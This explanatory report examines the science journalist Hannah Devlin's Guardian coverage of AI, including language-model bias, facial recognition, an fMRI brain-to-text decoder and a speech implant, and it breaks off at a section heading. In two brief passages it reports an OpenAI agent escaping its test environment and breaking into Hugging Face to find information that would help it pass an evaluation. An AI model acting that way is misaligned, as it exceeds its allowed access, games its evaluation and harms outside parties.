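# Hannah Devlin's reporting on artificial intelligence in the Guardian

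## Who is Hannah Devlin, and where does AI fit in her work?

Hannah Devlin is a British science correspondent at the Guardian, a London newspaper. She covers new research of almost any kind, from cancer treatment to fossils, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of her work. Since 2023 she has written about the dangers of AI, systems that turn brain scans into text, and what AI does for doctors and scientists. She is a reporter, so the opinions in those stories belong to the people she quotes.

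### Career

Devlin completed a physics degree at Imperial College London in 2004 and a doctorate at Oxford in 2008. Her thesis was on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and this training is an obvious help when she covers brain research. Biographies name the same doctorate slightly differently. The Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Hannah Devlin*, a profile from a body that trains reporters, has "biomedical imaging", while the RSA's *Hannah Devlin*, which dates from her years at The Times, has "brain imaging".

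She was working in newspapers before she finished it. In 2006 she went to The Times on a British Science Association media fellowship, which places scientists in newsrooms. After a year at Research Fortnight, a trade publication on research policy and funding, she got a permanent job at The Times in 2009 and later became its science editor. She moved to the Guardian in 2015. In a long podcast interview, Media Masters' *Hannah Devlin* (2017), she explained why she chose journalism over academic biomedicine and how writing for a paper without a paywall is different.

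Some of her work is about science as an institution. In July 2019 the Centre for Investigative Journalism ran a conference workshop with her on academic misconduct and the business of science, whose themes included conflicts of interest and money. She has also written occasional opinion pieces, such as "Why don't women win Nobel science prizes?" in 2017.

Her biographies usually add that she presents *Science Weekly*, the Guardian's science podcast, but that looks out of date. Madeleine Finlay and Ian Sample, the paper's science editor, hosted episodes in spring 2026, and Devlin appears as a guest. She discussed the week's news with Sample in September 2024, and the two made predictions for the year's science in January 2026.

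### How a science story comes about

Most news stories on a science page begin with a journal paper. The journal or the researchers' university writes a press release and often sends it to reporters a few days early under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The correspondent uses those days to read the paper, interview someone who worked on it and get a comment from a scientist who did not. In a short article, this outside comment may be the only check a reader gets on the researchers' account of their findings.

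In Britain, many reporters find such experts through the Science Media Centre, a press office for science. On a podcast from the Reuters Institute (2022), an Oxford centre that studies journalism, its director, Rasmus Nielsen, talked to the Science Media Centre's chief executive, Fiona Fox. He described her work as getting accurate, evidence-based information to the public and policymakers through journalists. He asked why her book on scientific controversies opens with the BBC, Greenpeace and the Guardian. Fox said she did not think those three were the problem, and that she opened with them because of the dispute over genetically modified crops.

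One of Devlin's own stories, from July 2026, has the usual parts. Researchers had pooled six long-running studies from several countries and reported that men's total testosterone fell by 54% between 1972 and 2019. They named obesity and diabetes as likely contributors and chemicals in the environment as a possible one. Some experts responded that obesity and diabetes could explain the whole trend. Including this disagreement makes the article useful, because a reader who saw only the 54% figure would not know that the cause was disputed. The research also contributed to a podcast episode and a longer feature, which discussed the doubts about the data at greater length.

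Some of Devlin's stories don't start from a research paper. In May 2026 she reported on an artificial eggshell from Colossal Biosciences, a company that wants to bring back the moa, an extinct flightless bird from New Zealand. The company had published no data, so the sceptical scientists in the story mattered more. In April she covered the sale on a Chinese website of health records from half a million volunteers in UK Biobank, a large medical research database. That was an ordinary news story, with officials and critics to ring.

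A correspondent normally writes the text of an article but not its headline. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, editors write the headlines and reporters rarely see them before publication, so every print journalist sooner or later says, "I don't write the headlines." Editors commonly also write the standfirst, the short summary between the headline and the article.

*When headlines go wrong*, from New Zealand's Science Media Centre, describes how a Guardian subeditor put an inaccurate headline and summary on an article about the autism researcher Simon Baron-Cohen's work on autistic traits. The case predates Devlin's time at the paper. The article itself may have been sound, but many readers only glance at the top of a story.

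Chris Elliott, who handled complaints as the Guardian's readers' editor, wrote that the paper had been too slow to correct a headline on the police shooting of Mark Duggan. iMediaEthics' *Guardian Corrects Headline, Readers' Editor Says Newspaper was too Slow to Address* quotes his strict rule for headlines and subheadings, that "they should never mislead about what is in the text". Even with that rule, an alarming or excited headline on one of Devlin's AI stories is weak evidence of what she wrote, and weaker evidence still of what she thinks.

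### Who covers AI at the Guardian

Most of the Guardian's AI news comes from its technology reporters. The Orwell Foundation lists Robert Booth as UK technology editor. He was previously social affairs correspondent. His recent work concentrates on AI, surveillance and technology in public services, according to *Robert Booth*, a profile by Bridgehead, a communications company that tracks health journalists. Dan Milmo covered the rise of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and pictures) as global technology editor, and London Tech Week's *Dan Milmo* lists him as technology business editor. Aisha Down also covers technology, and an online directory of journalists lists her under that subject in *Aisha Down*.

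Sample is the science editor, and Devlin and Nicola Davis are science correspondents. According to Common Dreams' *Ian Sample*, he joined the paper from New Scientist in 2003 and, like Devlin, has a doctorate, his in biomedical materials.

The same directory lists recent articles by each journalist, and these show how the desks differ. The entry for *Robert Booth* has 23 pieces from May to August 2026. Nine or ten are mainly about AI, depending on how one counts stories about the data company Palantir, and they cover subjects such as a US ban on exporting two Anthropic models, a union drive at Google DeepMind and the jailing of an anti-AI protester. The entry for *Dan Milmo* has 22 pieces from June and July. At least seven are about AI, including stories on a copyright settlement and OpenAI's staggered release of a new model. Both reporters' AI stories are about companies, governments and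 products, while a science correspondent would be more likely to get an AI story that came from a laboratory or a clinic.

That division is an inference from the articles, and it has exceptions. Booth wrote up a study by Oxford and Potsdam researchers, who found that AI drafting tools shift the meaning of people's messages on subjects like abortion and climate change. It is a research story that Devlin could easily have written. The science side also covers technology stories. Science Weekly's September 2026 run included an episode on OpenAI's solution of a famous mathematics problem and another, hosted by Sample, on how AI is reshaping our minds. The directory's entry for Ellie Sans, who is credited on Guardian podcasts, also lists an August episode about Moltbook, a social media site for AI assistants. Reporters from the two sides sometimes write together, as in 2017, when Devlin and Alex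 Hern, who covered technology, wrote an article on why so few women work in the industry.

### How much of her work is about AI

Devlin's own entry in the directory, *Hannah Devlin*, also has 23 pieces, from April to August 2026. None is mainly about AI, and none of the summaries mention it. Five are about sperm or testosterone. Six more are broadly medical, if the two on the UK Biobank leaks count. These six include pieces on a trial that found no benefit from a common knee operation and on a blood test that can detect thousands of genetic conditions in pregnancy. The rest include pieces on a Neanderthal's drilled tooth, giant octopuses, tool-using bees, homes at risk of subsidence, organic molecules on Mars and the fastest star in the Milky Way.

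Of these, the Biobank story comes closest to AI. The records had no names on them, but critics worried about re-identification, or working out who someone is from the remaining details. The story is about data security, and its only connection to AI is that medical AI needs large stores of patient records.

The directory compiles its list of her articles automatically from public sources, and the list is incomplete. *Hannah Devlin*, from Bridgehead's scan of the press for health and social care stories, includes a health article of hers dated 30 August 2026, but the directory's only August piece is the one about the star. The directory is therefore missing at least one article, and probably many more. Bridgehead says its scan is also partial. It found her on 11 of the 29 topics it follows, from cancer to assisted dying, and AI is not among the 11.

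Even a perfect sample of 23 articles could miss some AI coverage. If one in eight of her articles were about AI, the chance of drawing 23 in a row on other subjects would be (7/8)²³, or about 5%. So if the list is roughly a random draw, the share is probably not much above one in eight, but it could easily be one in twenty. Both collections also stop at the end of August, before the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's mathematics made AI a science story in a way it had seldom been. She may have written about it since.

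She did write about AI earlier. The Week's *Neurotechnology* credits her with the Guardian's May 2023 report on an AI system that reconstructed speech from brain scans. She can fairly be described as a science reporter who covers AI when the research involves it, and in mid-2026 she was mostly writing about other things.

Bridgehead's page also lists the people Devlin quotes most in her health stories. Eleven of the top fifteen are academics, and the others are a regulator, a clinician and two heads of organisations. If she chooses sources for AI stories the same way, she would quote university researchers more than company executives, but the list covers only health, so it doesn't show whether she does.

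### Bylines and two kinds of danger

The byline is the only dependable sign that Devlin wrote a story. It matters more for AI than for a subject like octopuses, because so many of her colleagues also cover AI. Several of the Guardian's best-known stories on the risk of extinction were written by other reporters, and a reader who remembers only that "the Guardian" reported something can easily credit the wrong person. When a byline has two names, both reporters are responsible for the article, and readers generally can't tell who wrote which paragraph.

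A byline also doesn't make a quoted opinion the reporter's own. In May 2026 Booth covered an Oxford lecture by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted that AI would help make a Nobel-level discovery within a year and warned of existential risks. Booth's job was to report Clark's forecasts accurately and to find people with other views, and he quoted experts who worried that relying on AI would dull people's thinking.

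Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance or false information. Booth reported a small example in July 2026, when the consumer group Which? found that AI summaries of hotel reviews on Tripadvisor played down serious complaints. One summary described a hotel as spotless even though it was facing a lawsuit over mass food poisoning.

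Present harms from AI have victims, or at least cases, that a reporter can check, but an existential risk is a forecast, so a reporter can only ask who makes it, on what grounds, and who disagrees.

Some events fit both arguments. In July 2026 Milmo reported that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was looking for information that would help it pass an evaluation. The break-in harmed a real company, whose security team stopped it. OpenAI called it unprecedented and warned that such incidents may become more common as AI advances. People who fear a permanent loss of control over AI can see it as an early, minor example of that danger.

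## What has she reported about the dangers of AI?

Devlin's reporting on the dangers of AI is mostly about present harms, and most of it predates ChatGPT. The exception is a July 2023 interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, though its headline was about schools. Other reporters wrote the Guardian's main stories about AI and human extinction.

### Who wrote the extinction stories

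In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Russell and Elon Musk were among the thousands who signed. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced he was leaving Google. Brown gives two reasons in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton was 75, and he had changed his mind about how humans and digital intelligence relate. He had come to think digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of one model can share whatever any of them learns. He feared people could lose control of them.

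On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement, a 22-word call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top US labs, according to Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026), an article from the AFP news agency. Geneva Abdul wrote the Guardian's report on the statement, *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (2023), and the Center credits her on its website.

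Dan Milmo wrote the story that autumn about Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models. Gomez objected that doomsday talk distracted from more immediate dangers, such as misinformation on a huge scale. He spoke shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where 28 countries including the US and China signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Ian Sample wrote the report on the 2024 Nobel prize in physics, which Hinton shared with John Hopfield.

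There is no known story by Devlin, alone or with a colleague, devoted to Hinton, the open letters, the extinction statement or the summit. She may still have written one, because the Guardian published a great deal about AI in those months.

### The Russell interview

Russell is a British professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and more than 1,500 universities use the AI textbook he co-wrote. Devlin interviewed him before he appeared at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, and the Guardian published the exclusive interview on 7 July 2023. It carries her byline, and *Technology is Catching Up with Seminal Thinkers in Education* (Dutton, 2023) cites her by name, with the date and page number (13) of the printed paper.

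Dutton's reference also gives the print headline, "AI will end traditional classrooms, expert says". Devlin wrote more cautiously that recent advances were "likely to spell the end" of the traditional classroom, and the online headline kept the word "likely". Someone who saw only the print headline would have thought the forecast was certain.

Russell expected chatbots to become personal tutors for any household with a smartphone. They might cover "most material through to the end of high school", and could perhaps give every child in the world a fairly good education by the end of the decade. He cited studies in which one-to-one teaching works two or three times as well as ordinary lessons. Oxford and Cambridge teach through tutors, he said, but there aren't enough adults to do that for every child, a limit that software would remove.

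Russell told Devlin that teachers and their unions might have "reasonable fears" of fewer jobs, "possibly even none", but he suggested that people would still be needed, perhaps to supervise playgrounds, run group exercises and teach civics and morality. Other outlets simplified his view. Business Insider's *The popularity of AI could spark 'reasonable' fears* (2023) kept the fears in its headline, while District Administration, a magazine for managers of American schools, left them out and presented the loss of teachers as Russell's own prediction. He then told Fox News that he didn't "necessarily" expect it. He said he would accept having 25% more teachers if that doubled the quality of education, with the teachers guiding small groups of children.

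He also warned that an AI tutor could indoctrinate children, and that it might not motivate them or help them learn to work together. "We haven't done the experiments," he said, so nobody knew whether an AI system would be enough for a child.

In the interview, Russell makes a much more detailed case for the benefit than for the dangers. He gives a date for the benefit, an effect size and a reason to expect it, but he doesn't estimate how likely the dangers are. The effect size comes from human tutors, though, so his forecast holds only if pupils also gain from individual attention when AI provides it.

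Dutton, the founding director of the Oxford Internet Institute, disagrees on this point. He notes that Alfred Bork, a computer scientist in California, was building interactive tutorials decades before ChatGPT. An Oxford tutor prepares students for exams that other people mark, which makes the tutor almost a partner with a personal stake in the result. Dutton doubts that AI can take over that relationship, so he expects it to support teachers. The education researcher George Veletsianos was less patient. He used the Guardian's headline as an example of people from outside education making the same failed prediction for decades.

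In a separate interview that week, SWI swissinfo.ch's *‘In 2023 governments woke up to the realities of AI’*, Russell said he expected AI to go on replacing routine mental and physical work, and thought a shortage of attractive jobs could weaken people's incentive to study. If he is right about both, children could get much better teaching while losing one of their main reasons to study.

Justin Reich, who interviewed 120 American teachers and students about AI, told the podcast host Jess Love that it might help some students modestly but that he didn't see it as transformational. Interviews about what people in schools think of AI can't measure how much pupils learn from it, and Russell's deadline is still a few years off.

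### Biased language software, 2017

Six years before the Russell interview, Devlin reported that language software was picking up human prejudices. A University of Bern catalogue credits her with the article, *AI programs exhibit racial and gender biases, research reveals*, which went online on 13 April 2017.

The research was Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). Its method was based on the implicit association test, in which people press keys to sort words into categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when two ideas they associate, such as flowers and pleasantness, share a key. Software has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers measured distances between words.

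They used GloVe, a program that reads a huge collection of web text and gives each word a vector, or list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, approaching 1 as the vectors point in closer directions. The Register's *Good job, everyone. We're making AI just as tediously racist and sexist* (2017) explains that "food" should be closer to "spaghetti" than to "shoe".

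To test a word w, the researchers took a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones and calculated

s(w) = (average cosine of w with A) − (average cosine of w with B).

A positive score means that w is closer to the pleasant words. They then compared two groups of words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over both groups together).

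The largest possible d is 2. To check that a result wasn't luck, they reshuffled the words between X and Y many times and counted how often a random split gave a difference as big as the real one.

Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects (d = 1.50), and names common among white Americans scored as more pleasant than names common among black Americans (d = 1.41). Male names were closer to words about careers, and female names were closer to words about family. The closer an occupation's name was to words for women, the more women did that job in the US, with a correlation of about 0.9.

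The occupation result shows why this kind of bias is hard to remove. Caliskan and colleagues distinguished morally neutral associations, like the one about insects, from prejudiced ones and from ones that describe the world as it is. A program that links nursing with women has learned a fact about the workforce, but it could still do damage if an employer used it to rank applicants for a nursing job. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* describes such programs as reflections of their creators, although here the bias came from millions of people's writing, whether or not the programmers shared it.

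The study measured associations between words and did not test any decisions about real people. Devlin's headline was accurate, but the harm it suggested depended on how companies used the software. The method is also dated, because GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, while today's large language models adjust a word's representation to the sentence around it.

### Reading faces, 2019 and 2020

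Her October 2019 article on facial recognition was headlined "'We are hurtling towards a surveillance state': the rise of facial recognition technology". A news feed lists Hannah Devlin as the article's author. The designer Laura Kalbag links to the article in a blog post titled *'We are hurtling towards a surveillance state'*, but credits it to "Anna Devlin", which must be a slip.

The opinion in the headline belongs to Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, though her own words were slightly different. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology and the surveillance state* (2019) quotes her as saying that identity checks on millions of people, to find a handful of suspects, take us "hurtling down the road towards a much more expansive surveillance state". The group also repeated that police must generally destroy fingerprint data after a certain time, but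 that no specific rule covered how long they could keep images of faces. It repeated, too, that a camera can capture someone's face without their knowledge.

Carlo also said the checks had no legal basis, although the High Court had ruled a month earlier that South Wales Police were using the technology lawfully. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

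According to a student blog at the University of Glasgow, 13 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by March 2026, still without a specific law governing it. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper adds in *The digital panopticon* that no statute requires independent oversight or reports of system failures, and that people the software misidentifies have few ways to seek redress.

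In February 2020 Devlin reported on software that claims to read emotions from faces. A feed again lists her as the author. Northeastern University's *AI systems claiming to 'read' emotions pose discrimination risks* summarises a warning from Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist there, that these products seem to ignore growing evidence that basic facial expressions vary between cultures.

Barrett and four colleagues had reviewed that evidence in 2019. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, quotes their conclusion that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. This objection is more basic than the usual complaint about accuracy, because a company can train a system on better pictures to stop it confusing two people's faces, but that won't help if a scowl often doesn't mean anger. People whose habits of expression differ from the software's norm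 are the most likely to suffer. The European Union later banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes.

### The dissent that reporters had to hand

By May 2023 these present harms had become a standard argument against the extinction statement. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* offered reporters comments from ten British-based academics. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist in Sheffield, said there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". He pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airports, much the same problems Devlin had been covering.

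Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at Bath, said the statement gave no scenario that would kill eight billion people, and that its authors should explain any they had in mind. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the talk of superintelligence a distraction that helped technology companies avoid responsibility for their decisions. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, was more worried about damage to democracy.

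Some of the ten took the warning seriously. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London wanted people to discuss and reduce the extinction risk, but gave misuse by humans a higher priority. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College argued that it is prudent to treat superintelligent systems as a threat unless we can prove they would be unable to wipe us out. That is a very low bar for calling something a threat, but he also described how existing AI could lead to disaster, such as through fake evidence that tips a conflict into nuclear war. Andrew Rogoyski at Surrey thought the threat could be real and expected it to take the form of an economic shock.

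Tony Cohn of Leeds was somewhat reassured because humans set AI systems' goals and the systems could perform only limited actions. The second point is less reassuring since an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, who complained that the safety debate neglected cybersecurity, now looks more far-sighted.

The argument returned in September 2026 after new warnings from inside the industry, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The science writer Philip Ball replied in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself had imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Aitken had made a similar claim in 2023. The charge is plausible against executives who sell the technology they warn about, but harder to make against Hinton, who left Google.

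## How did she report the AI that turns brain scans into text?

On 1 May 2023, the Guardian published Devlin's article "AI makes non-invasive mind-reading possible by turning thoughts into text". It was about a language decoder, a system developed at the University of Texas at Austin that turns recorded brain activity into text. Devlin explained the method well and reported its main limits. But she overstated the results, and the only person in the article who discusses misuse is one of the inventors.

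The inventors, Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth, published their paper in Nature Neuroscience the same day. Until then, decoding continuous speech had usually required electrodes surgically placed in or on the brain. Methods that worked from outside the head could mostly decode only single words or short phrases.

### From blood flow to sentences

The blood-flow signal that fMRI records takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after neurons fire, as Freeman explains in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (2023). Because of this lag, more than 20 words can affect a single image. Devlin, whose doctorate was on fMRI, explained the lag clearly and quoted Huth, who called the signal a "noisy, sluggish proxy" for what neurons do.

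To address this, the researchers looked for the meaning of a stretch of speech instead of its separate words. Three volunteers each spent 16 hours in the scanner, over 15 sessions, listening to podcasts and radio shows. The stories had to be entertaining because bored listeners produce worse data, according to MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person’s thoughts into words* (2023).

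The researchers then used GPT-1, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2018, to turn the stories into word vectors. Unlike the GloVe vectors in the 2017 bias study, these take account of the preceding words.

Next came a formula for each voxel, a cube of brain a few millimetres wide. It predicts the voxel's activity from the vectors of the words that the person heard in the previous few seconds. To find the best weights w, the researchers used ridge regression, which minimises

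‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

Here y is the voxel's recorded activity and X holds the word vectors, shifted in time to allow for the slow blood flow. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights to keep the formula from fitting random noise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, who rebuilt the method in *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), explain that it keeps only the 10,000 most informative voxels.

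All this goes from words to brain activity, and a decoder has to go the other way. It does so by guessing:

1. GPT-1 suggests words that could plausibly come next, which produces a small pool of candidate sentences.
2. The formulas predict the brain activity that each candidate would cause.
3. The decoder compares the predictions with the real scan and keeps the candidates that fit best.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the end of the story.

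When one volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet" from the scan. The meaning is close, but "I" has become "she", and someone without a licence may well have started to learn.

### "Mind-reading" and "uncanny accuracy"

Devlin wrote that the decoder could reconstruct speech with "uncanny accuracy" while people listened to a story, or even when they "silently imagined one". The Week quoted both phrases and credited her. Whether the phrases are fair depends on how one measures accuracy.

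The strictest measure is the word error rate, the number of words one would have to change, add or delete to recover the original, divided by the original's length. It was between 92% and 94%, according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*. The measure gives no credit for a paraphrase, so a decoded sentence can keep the original's meaning and still have a high error rate. In the driving example, only "yet" is right, and matching the seven-word original takes nine corrections, an error rate of 129%.

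A more lenient measure uses a language model to compare meanings. By this measure, the decoder beat chance at 72% to 82% of the points in the stories, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*. Chance here meant text that the language model generated without any brain data. The result is good evidence that the scans contain information about the story, but a decoded sentence can be closer in meaning to the story than random text and still be badly wrong.

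"Uncanny accuracy" is a generous description of those results, though Devlin was not alone in being impressed by the results for heard stories. Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the results "just look really good", and the magazine wrote of a "surprising level of accuracy".

The phrase is much harder to defend for imagined stories. Volunteers silently told one of five short stories they had rehearsed, and the researchers could identify it from the decoded text, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). Decoding was less accurate than for heard speech. Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht who uses fMRI in the same way, told the Science Media Centre that the results for inner speech and silent films were statistically significant but "too poor" for a trustworthy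 device. He also complained of exaggerated promises about practical uses.

Most people would also take "mind-reading" in the headline to mean picking up whatever someone happens to be thinking, which the study didn't test. An editor probably wrote the headline, but it matched Devlin's text. She wrote in her first sentence that the system allowed people's thoughts to be read without surgery for the first time.

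Devlin's most specific claim about performance was that the decoded text closely, and sometimes precisely, matched the intended meaning about half the time. This comes almost word for word from the university's press release, UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), which gives no source for the figure and doesn't define a close match. The figure may come from a comprehension test in the paper, in which people who had read only the decoded text could answer nine of 16 questions about the story. But that result doesn't show how much of the text matched the intended meaning. Devlin gave the claim without attribution, so a reader would naturally take it for one of the paper's main results.

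Both decoded examples in her article are also in the release, and they are real but flattering. Scientific American chose a longer passage, in which someone presses their face to a bedroom window, expecting to see eyes staring back, and finds only darkness. The decoder's version left out the fear that gave the scene its point. In it, the person walks up to the window, opens it, stands on tiptoe and sees nothing.

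Devlin's article would have been better if it had quoted a sceptic. Her two outside experts were Tim Behrens of Oxford, who found the work "technically extremely impressive", and Shinji Nishimoto of Osaka, who called it a significant advance. MIT Technology Review quoted Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris, who said that the AI model "makes up sentences from vague information" about the general subject and doubted that the work was close to reading thoughts. His description fits the method, since GPT-1 supplies the grammar and the scan only helps to choose between candidate wordings.

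### Limits and mental privacy

Devlin reported the decoder's limits. It often got pronouns wrong, and Huth said his team didn't know why. When the researchers tried it on a person whose scans hadn't been used to train it, the output was unintelligible. Volunteers could also block it by thinking of animals or silently telling themselves a different story. She might have added that it couldn't recover the names of people or places, a serious gap for a patient who wants to ask for someone.

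These failures are also the researchers' main answer to worries about mental privacy. If a decoder works only on someone who has spent 16 hours training it and is still willing to cooperate, nobody can use it in secret. Tang addresses misuse about two-thirds of the way through the article, between the limits and the outside comment. He said the team took the concerns very seriously, and that people should use such technology only when they want to. The press release includes the same quotation, along with the fact that he and Huth had applied for a patent.

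Neither outside expert mentioned misuse, and Behrens even looked forward to reading a dreaming person's thoughts. A dreamer can't decide to think of animals instead, so this was an obvious place to ask about consent, but Devlin presented it only as a research opportunity.

Other reporters covered privacy in more depth. Gopala Anumanchipalli, a neural engineer at Berkeley, told Science News that he was glad the researchers had tested privacy, and that it is hard to pause research after the fact. Freeman reported that Tang told reporters the protections "could all change as technology gets better" and that he wanted policies to protect mental privacy before that happened. Devlin included Tang's reassurance but not this warning.

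An alarming article would have been worse, though. Goebel thought it "virtually impossible" to read someone's mind secretly with this decoder, and Tara Spires-Jones of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre there was "likely a very long way to go" before people need to worry. But nobody knows how long a prisoner under threat could keep thinking about animals, as volunteers did for a few minutes in the tests under far easier conditions.

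### What later research changed

The limit that has changed most is that the decoder failed on people it had not been trained on. Tang and Huth reported a way round this in *Current Biology* in February 2025. Their new method needs only about an hour of scans from a new person, who can spend that hour watching silent films such as Pixar shorts, according to Airhart (2025), in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*. Aphasia makes it hard to produce or understand language, so many people who have it could never train a decoder by listening to stories for 16 hours.

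The method uses a converter, a set of formulas trained on scans of two people watching the same film to predict the activity in one brain from the activity in the other. The converter can then translate the new person's scans into a form that the existing decoder can use. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024), an earlier version of the work, tested this on three people, using the other two as references each time. A decoder trained on ten hours of a person's own data scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. Decoders trained on the other people's data scored 9.2 when the converter was trained on stories and 8.3 when it was trained on films, or 60% and 54% of the full score.

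Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example from the 2025 study. The storyteller was a waitress in an ice cream parlour who knew she didn't want to stay there. The decoder's text was about someone in a boring job who had to take orders and didn't like them.

The new person still has to cooperate, and can still block the decoder by thinking of something else. But Devlin's statement that the system was useless on anyone else is now true only if that person hasn't had an hour of scans. Tang and Huth also pointed out a new problem with consent, because someone who agrees to be scanned while watching a film has no reason to suspect that the recording could help decode language from their brain.

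By October 2026 there were signs that even the hour might not always be necessary. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, used scans of 227 people who spoke Chinese, English or French. Their decoder beat the 2023 Texas method on every measure and every dataset. They also trained decoders on Chinese speakers and tested them on French speakers from a separate study. These decoders were better than an untrained network at picking which of 12 passages a person was hearing. That is far easier than writing out what someone hears, so the result doesn't threaten anyone's privacy yet, but it suggests that people's brains arrange meanings similarly enough for a decoder trained on some people to work on others.

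The other big step was turning mental images into text. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people for about 17 hours each while they watched short videos and later recalled some of them. He trained his system on written captions of the videos. To describe a new scan, the system starts from a meaningless placeholder and changes words over 100 rounds, keeping the versions whose meaning best matches the brain activity. When people were watching a video, the descriptions identified the right one out of 100 about half the time. When they recalled a video with their eyes closed, the figure was nearly 40% for the best volunteers. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

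Horikawa's method worked almost as well when he left out the brain's language areas, which is promising for people with aphasia. It is also closer to mind-reading than anything in the Texas paper, but the volunteers were recalling videos they had already seen, prompted by a written cue. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface", because the text reflects the language model and the training captions as well as the brain. He also warns that such systems could reveal thoughts before a person chooses to put them into words, and that better ways of matching one brain to another could weaken the protection that comes from having to train the system at length on each person.

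It is fair to ask how much of any decoder's text comes from the brain. Suvakovic and colleagues built a newer kind that feeds scans straight into a modern language model. It picked the correct next word from 100 options 43% of the time, but it did just as well when they replaced all the scans with zeros, because the language model had been guessing from the preceding words. The Texas decoder passed a similar check in 2023, when it beat text generated without brain data, so the scans contributed at least something to its output, although Brette questioned how much.

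Portability has improved more slowly. Devlin reported that the team hoped to move from fMRI, which needs a room-sized machine, to a wearable device that also measures blood flow. Freeman reported that when the researchers blurred their scans to imitate such a device, the decoding got worse but did not fail completely. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, tried faster signals with 723 participants. They decoded single words better from magnetic sensors than from electrodes on the scalp, although the electrodes are much easier to wear.

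### Speech from implants

In August 2023 Devlin reported on a paralysed woman who spoke through a digital avatar, a face on a screen with a synthetic voice. Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman With Paralysis Can Speak by Thinking With a Brain Implant* quotes Nick Ramsey, a neuroscientist in Utrecht who took no part in the study, as telling Devlin, "We're at a tipping point."

The woman, Ann, had lost her speech after a stroke when her daughter was 13 months old. She normally typed by moving her head, according to UCSF's *How Artificial Intelligence Gave Paralyzed Woman Her Voice Back* (2023). Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of her brain, over the areas that control speech. When she tried to say a sentence, AI software turned the signals meant for her lips, tongue and throat into text, a voice and facial movements.

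The implant was far more accurate than the scanner. Devlin reported that it got 28% of words wrong in a test of more than 500 phrases and produced 78 words a minute, roughly half the pace of ordinary conversation. Readers could use those figures to judge the system. Her May article gave no error rate, and a word error rate above 90% would have been hard to reconcile with "uncanny accuracy".

The avatar story is the only Guardian report on speech implants that can safely be credited to Devlin. DeGeurin reports in *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* that the same Californian researchers have since shortened the delay before the voice speaks and are now working on tone and pitch.

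Ann's implant raised fewer worries about privacy than the scanner did, because it responded only when she tried to speak. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes a newer implant that picks up, in real time, words a person says only in their head. Goebel had predicted in 2023 that the danger to privacy would come from implants rather than scanners. The inventors of the inner-speech device evidently shared this concern, since they also tested letting the user switch it on by thinking of a password.

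## How has she reported AI in medicine and scientific research?

Devlin's main story on medical AI since 2023 is about a study in which health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of doctors. She also covered hospitals' plans for AI in 2018 and 2019, and in 2026 she helped expose leaks of health records from UK Biobank. She has no known stories about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, or about how large language models affect the reliability of research.

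### ChatGPT's bedside manner

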